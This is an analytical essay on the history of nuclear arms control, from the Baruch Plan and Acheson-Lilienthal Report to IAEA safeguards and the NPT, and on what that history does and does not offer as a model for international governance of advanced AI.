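# Nuclear arms control as a model for governing advanced AI

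## Why AI researchers study nuclear arms control

Nuclear arms control uses agreements to limit how many nuclear weapons a state may hold, which types it may hold, and whether it may test or use them. Scientists brought the idea to governments in 1944, a year before the first bomb exploded. Since about 2015, researchers who study AI governance (the laws, institutions and agreements that might keep AI safe) have studied the history of nuclear arms control for models and warnings.

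In July 2020 Michael Aird, then about six months into a research career, posted *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate* (MichaelA, 2020) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. The fourth of his ten topics was the history of efforts to regulate technology or steer its development, and the fifth was the history of proliferation and non-proliferation efforts, for nuclear weapons or for other weapons and technologies. He says almost nothing more about the fifth. He doesn't mention the Baruch Plan or any treaty, and the only reading he suggests is two works by an author called Grace, which he admits he had not properly read. His broader complaint, which has more substance, is that people in his community without training in history had written brief analyses of many such topics, others had possibly made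 big decisions based on them, and nobody had followed up with anything more rigorous.

The complaint was soon out of date, at least for the nuclear case. Eight months later, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covered the years 1943 to 1951 at length, and a good deal more work has followed.

### The basic terms

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defines as material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice, that means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. Because some neutrons escape, the reaction sustains itself only above a certain quantity, the critical mass, as the K1 Project's *Nuclear Weapons 101* explains. A bomb needs only a small amount of fissile material, which IEER's *Fissile Material Basics* puts at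 about 15 to 20 kilograms for uranium.

The hard part of building a nuclear weapon is making the fissile material. Less than one percent of natural uranium is the isotope that bombs use, so a state has to mine uranium, process it and then enrich it, usually by spinning it as a gas in long rows of centrifuges. To make plutonium, a state irradiates uranium in a reactor and then extracts the plutonium from the spent fuel at a reprocessing plant. Few states have ever been able to do either on an industrial scale. A state that has the material still has to build a warhead (the explosive device) and a delivery vehicle (the missile or aircraft that carries it).

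Arms control limits weapons that states have or could build, whereas disarmament eliminates them and non-proliferation keeps them from spreading to states or groups that lack them. All three depend on verification, which means checking whether the parties are complying with their commitments.

A training run is the large computation that produces an AI model. It uses computing power, or compute, supplied by specialized chips, and its output is the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Researchers most often compare compute to fissile material. The weights have no good nuclear counterpart because they are a file, so a thief could copy them without limit, which is impossible with a stolen warhead. Running a large model would still require chips, however.

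In June 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under the control of an international body, but the talks had failed by the end of the year. Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. A partial ban on nuclear tests came in 1963, after a dispute over a complete ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats that dispute as a warning for AI. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* dates the start of serious negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to 1965. The treaty was concluded in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Washington and Moscow then agreed to a series of limits on their own arsenals: SALT in 1972 and 1979, the INF Treaty in 1987, START in 1991, and New START in 2010, which expired in February 2026.

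Nuclear arms control is in poor condition just as people want to use it as a model for governing AI. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the agreements of past decades as having collapsed. The United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, according to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026).

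### What the researchers have studied

Hatz (2025) mapped the literature in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for artificial intelligence paired with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", then followed up the reference lists. She kept English-language work that was mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging substantially with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to military AI, which left 43 works. These criteria would tend to exclude people who examined the comparison and found nothing useful in it, so her results may underrepresent that view.

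The 43 fall into four problem areas.

- **Early development.** These studies look at the years when physicists knew that a bomb was possible and nobody had one. Grace, in 2015 (presumably one of the works Aird linked), examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret and found limited or ambiguous success. Ord, in 2022, took a harsher view of secrecy. Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and Ord concludes that AI developers cannot put off safety research until just before they build something powerful, because rivals would be too close behind to leave them the time.
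- **International security and strategy.** Here the borrowing is mostly of theory, such as deterrence and the dynamics of races. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined a model of the nuclear security dilemma with one of patent races, and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the favourite model, and also a frequent target.
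- **Domestic safety regulation.** These authors look to the rules for nuclear power stations, including the requirement that an operator show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold. Hatz finds them the most optimistic group.

Hatz also notices that early studies mostly drew on the 1940s, the discovery of fission and the first attempts at control, while more recent ones draw on the IAEA, the NPT and the later treaties. She tentatively attributes this shift to how fast AI has developed, and worries that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish. Choosing later nuclear comparisons as AI advances also assumes that AI is developing as nuclear technology did, which is the point in dispute.

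### Likenesses and differences

People cite a few broad similarities between nuclear technology and AI. Both are dual-use, since an AI model that helps design drugs may also help someone design a pathogen. Both could cause catastrophic harm, and both arrived amid rivalry between great powers. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) explicitly bases the comparison on consequences and not on physics, which seems right. But the possibility that both could be equally terrible is only a reason to want equally serious controls, not evidence that the same controls would work.

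*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) identifies a more useful similarity, though it otherwise criticizes the analogy. Bombs and large AI models are both made through a defined process that requires finite physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for bombs and advanced chips for AI models. If any nuclear control carries over to AI, it will probably be because of this similarity.

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the nuclear case as the best available, but they also list where the comparison fails. States funded and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop AI and will probably continue to, whatever governments decide. Governments guarded nuclear technology closely, while AI research has been international and largely public. AI was already a major economic technology when they wrote, whereas the economic value of nuclear energy was unclear in the 1940s. A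 bomb is obviously dangerous, but the accident risks of AI are, in their words, "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". Those risks are probably also harder to manage, because AI, unlike a power station, is a complex adaptive system. Compared with AI, nuclear tests and missile deployments are easier for outsiders to detect, and governments can control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to other industries.

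Their last difference concerns strategic value, and it may be the most damaging for anyone who hopes to negotiate ceilings. Once a state has a secure second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons to retaliate after absorbing an attack, further warheads add little, so a cap costs it little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) comes at the same fact from the other end: even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Put together, the nuclear curve jumps and then flattens, and the AI curve just keeps climbing. (The AI Frontiers article concedes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might produce a jump of its own.)

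Nuclear weapons and AI differ in their history as well as their technology. The negotiators of the 1940s had just been allies in a catastrophic war, and the world had seen two cities destroyed. The destruction of those cities gets a lot of weight in the debate, perhaps too much. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several of the people involved thought they could not stop it anyway, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to establish.

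### The critics

The strongest argument against copying nuclear non-proliferation is economic. An AI Frontiers article describes the regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", whose members supply countries that want nuclear power but refuse those that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. For AI, the obvious candidate is chips, and the article acknowledges that their supply is highly concentrated. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of whatever chips a developer has. Restricting access to the most advanced AI would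 also achieve very little if freely downloadable models slightly behind the best are good enough for most purposes.

Uranium ore is fairly common and plutonium is made in reactors, so the article is wrong to treat them as scarce minerals. The scarce resource is the industrial capacity to turn them into bomb material, much as it is with chips. The objections about smuggling and catching up therefore concern how well controls work, and nuclear controls are imperfect too. The point about algorithms is much harder to answer. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes eight kilograms of plutonium, while the most advanced weapons programmes can manage with 3.5, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Physical limits have kept that saving to a little over half. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute that a given AI capability requires, so a threshold that covers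 every dangerous training run this year may miss some of them later.

Klyman and Piliero add that AI has no equivalent of the line between civil and military nuclear work. A state can run a reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. They say those two steps have no peaceful purpose, which is an overstatement, since some research reactors and naval vessels run on highly enriched uranium and plutonium can serve as reactor fuel. Röhrlich observes that most proliferation crises have been disputes over where the line lies, and that negotiators had to draw it. Still, nuclear negotiators could argue over something measurable, such as a percentage of enrichment, and it is hard to think of a similar number that separates an AI model for legitimate chemistry from one for making poisons. Klyman and Piliero would rather restrain conduct than possession, and cite the 2015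 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by cyberattack.

Another worry is that the analogy, whatever its merits, leads to bad policy. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) collects examples of its official use. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks this framing is steering policy off course when the US government needs space and time to deal with the dangers.

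The history gives her some support. Fear of a German bomb drove the original project, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). This shows that people can be badly wrong about whether they are in a race, though not that today's rivals have given up. The label also misdescribes who is competing. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment in AI are all private, so a government could not monopolize the technology as it did nuclear technology during the war.

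Gibbons does accept one part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. The model's harm would be less direct, since it would come through people who later misuse it, but both decisions depend heavily on one person's judgement. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. A similar limit on company heads would be a matter of domestic law, and LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than creating an international framework.

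### Whether the comparison survives

Hatz replies that many researchers do not use the analogy in the way the critics attack. In the 43 works she examines, she finds three other uses. Nuclear history supplies concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues rework mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a stand-off in which each power refrains from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. It also supplies warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. Finally, it widens the range of options that people will discuss, because officials in the 1940s seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. She argues that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, and that the differences can be what makes a warning useful.

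This is a good defence of studying the history, but its point about warnings needs qualifying. Differences between nuclear weapons and AI can show that a nuclear success will not transfer, but a nuclear failure holds a lesson for AI only if the two cases are alike in the relevant way. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning only if whatever made it fail is likely to make an AI plan fail too. Borrowed concepts can also mislead. "Mutual assured destruction" assumes that retaliation is certain, and someone has to check whether sabotage of an AI project would be nearly as certain. Gibbons's examples show what can happen when officials adopt the phrase and nobody checks.

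Hatz's reply does not help proposals to copy a nuclear institution. She says that her three uses do not require "the close similarity that direct policy transfer would demand", so direct transfer still requires it. An advocate of an IAEA for AI therefore has to show that AI has the features that let the original work. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study of four earlier technologies, suggests what those features are. A broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that someone can monitor and control. The largest training runs plausibly meet all three conditions today, but a model whose weights are already free to download fails or nearly fails the last two.

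Even if nuclear controls were a perfect technical match for AI, that would not show they could be adopted. In Röhrlich's reading, states built the non-proliferation regime from the instruments they were willing to agree on, rather than the most foolproof ones available. The IAEA's design is the result of a particular bargain, so anyone who copies it for AI would still have to find out whether the United States, China and a handful of companies want anything like it.

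## The Baruch Plan and what AI researchers take from its failure

The reasons the Baruch Plan failed go back two years before Bernard Baruch had anything to do with the subject.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. Bohr feared an arms race after the war, and asked both men to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on the international control of atomic energy. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, he gave no details of how this would work. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt saw him as a possible security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

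In November 1945, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, produced a step-by-step plan. A United Nations agency would first spread basic science. UN inspectors would come next, while countries gradually exchanged information about their raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to bargain with. When it didn't, he adopted a version of Bush's plan, and in December Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem.

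### The Acheson-Lilienthal design

The Americans now needed something to propose. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Three others were executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. The fifth was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos and wrote most of their report.

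Like most people, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first favored a treaty against atomic weapons, enforced by inspectors. They explain in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* why they gave this up. Peaceful and military work share most of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owner intended. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, checking people as well as meters. Inspectors who only inspected would fall behind the science and fail to recognize a new kind of factory, and few good scientists would want the job. The consultants worried most about rivalry. As long as nations ran the dangerous plants themselves, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat too.

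Their solution was to change what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would have a monopoly on every dangerous activity: mining and refining uranium and thorium, enriching uranium, making plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would no longer have to judge intent. The Authority would also do its own research, so that the people looking for secret plants would know best how to build one.

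Nations and companies could still do most research, make medical isotopes, and run power reactors under licence on fuel leased from the Authority. But the consultants expected the Authority, which existed only as a proposal, to generate about half of all atomic power in its own reactors.

The consultants also planned for a breakdown. The Authority would spread its mines, plants and stockpiles among countries so that no nation had a decisive share. The consultants acknowledged that UN guards could not stop a determined government from seizing the plants on its soil, but other countries would have similar plants to protect them. Security would therefore depend on countries being about equally able to rearm, which meant putting bomb-making capacity in countries that had none. Baruch later estimated that a country that seized such a plant might have a bomb within twelve months.

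The weakest part of the design was "denaturing", which meant mixing the bomb material with another isotope of the same element that ordinary chemistry cannot separate out. The mixture would still run a reactor but would not readily make a bomb, so leasing it to nations would be fairly safe. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the denaturant with a large enough effort, but the public heard something more reassuring. Within two weeks of publication, twelve scientists from the wartime project, including Oppenheimer, issued a clarification through the U.S. State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that building and using a plant to reverse the denaturing would probably take one to three years, but that a country that already had such a plant might need only months. Zaidi and Dafoe count denaturing as a failed gamble on a technical fix. That seems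 right for plutonium but too harsh for uranium, since ordinary reactor fuel is still too dilute to go straight into a bomb.

### What Baruch changed, and what Gromyko offered

Truman chose Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no great power could escape by using its Security Council veto. The consultants had wanted the Authority to do all the mining, but Baruch let the form of control depend on local conditions and promised to interfere as little as possible with private business. Zaidi and Dafoe take this to mean that private companies would do the mining and refining.

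Zaidi and Dafoe also count an opening survey of Soviet resources among Baruch's changes. They call it a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could learn what the Soviets had and then walk away. But the consultants had already written that the Authority's first job must be to control raw materials. They had also reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Baruch made the plan harsher, but much of the imbalance was already in the consultants' version.

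Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order. His treaty would ban atomic weapons at once and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Two committees under the Security Council would handle compliance and the exchange of information.

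Either plan would have left one country exposed if it had stopped halfway. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners where its uranium was, and probably its plants too, while the United States still had its bombs and would have known where to aim them. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to "reveal her only two cards immediately", meaning its scientific progress and its ore. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own. It would have kept its know-how and could probably have rearmed first, but that would have been little reassurance in a crisis. Because only the United States had bombs, it is hard to think of an order of steps that would have spared both countries this risk.

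The veto probably mattered less, though it took up much of the argument. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond without the Security Council's permission, by war if necessary. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that it was hard for him to compromise.

### The vote and the Soviet bomb

On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report built on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, written that day for the New York Herald Tribune, places it in the Commission, as does a cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home the same evening. The Soviet Union had no veto in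 the Commission, but it had one in the Security Council, where the report went next.

Kihss called the result a triumph for the American plan. He also recorded that Gromyko accepted majority voting for the inspectors' routine work, so the two sides were closer on inspection than later accounts suggest, at least in their stated positions. They still disagreed about punishment and about whether the ban should come first. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, according to a chronology published by ICAAD, but the Soviet Union voted against it.

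The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had usually said the Soviets would need twenty years. Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in September 1944 that another country could catch up within four years.

### Could it have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They think better policymaking in Washington would probably not have changed the result. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a mortal threat, because it would have exposed his nuclear programme to attack and opened his regime to outsiders. In their account, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda by mid-1946.

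For the American side, they rely most on the historian Gregg Herken, whose evidence places a large share of the blame on Washington. Officials overestimated how long their monopoly would last, and many thought it gave them power over Moscow. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a compromise. Oppenheimer came to a similar view. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos, Summerscales (2026) quotes him calling the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Although Oppenheimer accepted that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the plan failed, he also blamed Washington for relying on UN forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

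For the Soviet side, Zaidi and Dafoe draw on David Holloway and on Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who describe Stalin as fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection are consistent with this account. Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or want one.

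The Soviet evidence is probably enough to conclude that no plan would have worked while Stalin was in charge. But that does not excuse the American plan, which was a poor test of Soviet intentions because its terms were so lopsided that the Soviets would have rejected them even if they had been willing to accept fairer ones.

If the Baruch Plan failed because of Stalin's character, its failure is little guide to how today's leaders would handle AI. The order of steps is a more general problem that will come up whenever one side is ahead and each has secrets that an inspector would expose.

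### The lessons for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's most hopeful lesson is that radical plans can become official policy, given a spectacular technology and a feeling that ordinary politics has failed. But the opening for international control was brief. Hiroshima created it in August 1945, news of Soviet atomic spies damaged it the following February, and Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. The Americans spent its first months working out what they wanted. When Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, put his proposal to the cabinet in September 1945, some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, asks, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" If so, people who want international control of AI should be drafting the details now.

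Advocates of international control of AI should also expect some allies with other motives. Byrnes set up the Acheson committee partly to keep atomic policy out of the hands of Congress. Other officials backed negotiations because the public liked them and the Soviets would take the blame if the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the support of such officials was crucial because they held power, but that it vanished when circumstances changed. They also suggest looking for officials who are about to leave office, since Stimson made his case for international control just before he retired.

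Their evidence on secrecy is mostly about the harm it did at home. Groves controlled the information, so he could win an argument by telling his opponents that they lacked the facts. Secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from contesting his forecast of a long monopoly. In January 1946 military planners wrote a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, though the country still had only about seven at the end of that year. As Ord points out, the same secrecy failed to keep out Soviet spies. Rivals may likewise learn a good deal about a secret AI project while the officials who are supposed to oversee it do not.

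The scientists who might have improved the American plan spent most of 1946 fighting over whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy in the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe want technical experts at the centre of policymaking, but add that these experts need political skill, which the atomic scientists often lacked.

The order of steps may be the most useful part of the Baruch Plan to study. If the United States proposed an international AI authority that began by counting every country's advanced chips and inspecting their data centres, and took over the leading American models only at the end, China would see the same problem Stalin saw. It would have to open itself to inspection before the United States gave up its advantage. A plan of this kind can also turn into a threat. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet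 atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

Since 2024 some campaigners have called for a "Baruch Plan for AI". The name is odd, because most of what deserves reviving is in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report's central idea can be applied to AI. If only a licensed body may carry out training runs above a certain size, any unlicensed run is a violation, and inspectors need not guess what the model is for. But the idea depends on a scarce input. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s prospectors had found uranium to be more abundant than believed, so controlling the mines was no longer workable, and the IAEA, the weaker body that followed, never tried to. Better algorithms could make a limit based on chips unworkable too.

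The Baruch Plan is only one case, and a strange one. Zaidi and Dafoe raise this objection and concede that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, for example if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. That concession is somewhat at odds with calling the outcome "overdetermined". They therefore put less weight on the outcome and study the many decisions along the way to learn how officials handle information and form beliefs.

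That works well for secrecy, where most of the many separate episodes support the same conclusion. It works much less well for the claim that radical plans can get a hearing, because there was only one such opening, and Zaidi and Dafoe themselves attribute much of it to the terrible war that had just ended. AI may come to need international control without a war or a Hiroshima to persuade anyone.

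## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors and proposals for an AI equivalent

By 1953 three countries had the bomb, and governments no longer expected an international body to own the world's uranium. That December, President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly a much more modest plan, which became known as Atoms for Peace. Countries with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. Eisenhower recommended the plan partly because it could start before countries agreed on a worldwide inspection system.

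The IAEA opened in 1957, but its fuel store never became a major source of fuel because suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly. Inspection, which Eisenhower had hoped to put off, became the agency's best-known work. At first it covered only particular reactors and materials, so a country could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build another one that wasn't inspected.

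The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 closed that gap for the states that joined. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI that the parties will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for this and provides no inspectors to check it. Any party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

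### How safeguards work

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a system that starts with each state declaring how much nuclear material it has and where. The operator of each plant keeps accounts of what came in, what went out and what should be left. Inspectors compare these accounts with the material itself and check the building against its declared layout, since an unexplained pipe could be used to remove material. They seal the containers they have measured and leave cameras running between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. As long as the seals and footage are intact, inspectors can rely on their last measurement. They call this "continuity of knowledge".

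Measuring every container would take too long, so inspectors take a random sample. Suppose a store has N containers and the state has secretly emptied d of them. If inspectors check n, each emptied container escapes notice with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. To have a probability p of finding at least one, inspectors need that last figure to equal 1 − p, which gives

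n ≈ N(1 − (1 − p)^(1/d))

Suppose a state stores plutonium in 200 containers of 0.8 kg each. The IAEA's "significant quantity", the amount needed for a first bomb, is 8 kg, so the state would have to empty 10 containers. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors must check 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)), or about 41, at random. If a single container held enough for a bomb, only one would be empty and they would have to check 180. The state could avoid emptying any container by taking 40 grams from each of the 200, so inspectors also have to measure some containers precisely enough to notice that 5% is missing.

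If the figures do not add up and the state cannot explain why, the matter goes to the IAEA's board of 35 countries. The board can refer the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the agency itself can only supply information.

### What inspectors found and what they missed

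Counting containers works only at sites that inspectors know about. Iraq belonged to the treaty and was inspected regularly through the 1980s while it ran a large secret weapons programme. Some of that work took place at the complex inspectors were visiting. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 war and the Security Council gave them much wider powers. Baker judges that Iraq had come close to a bomb.

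Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories for centrifuge parts. They also let inspectors visit other places at short notice and take swabs, which can pick up tiny traces of enriched uranium. Inspectors could already request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but the request was close to an accusation. The Protocol made visits to undeclared sites more routine. It is optional, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

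Inspectors still have to know where to go. The IAEA has no spies and depends heavily on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give it. An exiled opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. Tips can also be wrong. In early 2003 the United States insisted that Iraq had revived its bomb programme, but the inspectors had found no evidence of this and turned out to be right.

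Baker finds no known major failure where the Additional Protocol is in force. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because he counts at most a few serious attempts to cheat, and a successful attempt would not be known. Inspectors under the older system repeatedly missed secret facilities, though he adds that all the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

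Baker's statement holds even for North Korea, provided the country had no bomb by 1992, which is likely. That year, inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring. When that deal collapsed in 2002, it expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003 and extracted plutonium from the fuel that the inspectors had been guarding. Baker's statement is only about detection, however, and although other countries knew about the program, they did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in October 2006.

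### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might have nuclear weapons within ten years. Asterisk lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China tested a bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and India, Israel and South Africa built theirs outside it. South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany joined the treaty and never built any.

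The treaty may not deserve full credit for this apparently perfect record, because the countries most willing to sign had the least to give up. Sweden had largely abandoned its weapons work by the time it joined. Australia, Japan and West Germany had American protection. Taiwan and South Korea explored a bomb in the 1970s but stopped because the United States, which both relied on for defence, pressed them to. Most other countries never tried. A brief from the Quincy Institute likewise treats the treaty system as only one of several kinds of great-power cooperation against the spread of the bomb.

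The treaty probably did more to make restraint last than to create it. A country that has given up the bomb wants to know that its neighbours have too, and safeguards help reassure it. They also document breaches that were previously only suspected, which makes it easier for other countries to apply pressure. Nobody knows how many nuclear states there would be without the treaty. Alliances also deserve a large share of the credit for restraint, and an AI treaty would not automatically come with equivalent alliances.

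### The treaty in 2026

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. A day later Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that inspectors have not been allowed back to the bombed sites and Iran has not said what became of its highly enriched uranium. The last known stock was 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade and enough for perhaps ten bombs. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. The agency also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant. Iran declared that plant just before the war, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began.

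A second war started in February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, but Russia and China can veto any sanctions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). In November, Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty.

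Iran had stockpiled uranium that was hard to explain by any civilian need, and it had obstructed inspectors for years. Even so, other governments may notice that two nuclear powers, one of which never joined the treaty, bombed a country under inspection. The bombing makes it harder to dismiss Stalin's objection to the Baruch Plan, that inspections would help an enemy choose targets.

The same dispute caused the treaty's Review Conference in May 2026 to end without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the immediate cause to a line in the final draft saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks.

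The older grievance is about disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states argued with one another in public but worked together to strip the draft of specific commitments to reduce their arsenals. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control was also dropped. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five that they were wrong to expect other states to keep their side of the bargain regardless.

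### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Any project above a threshold of capability or compute would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They did not propose stopping the development of superintelligence, and thought that doing so would require something like global surveillance and might still fail. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as a model.

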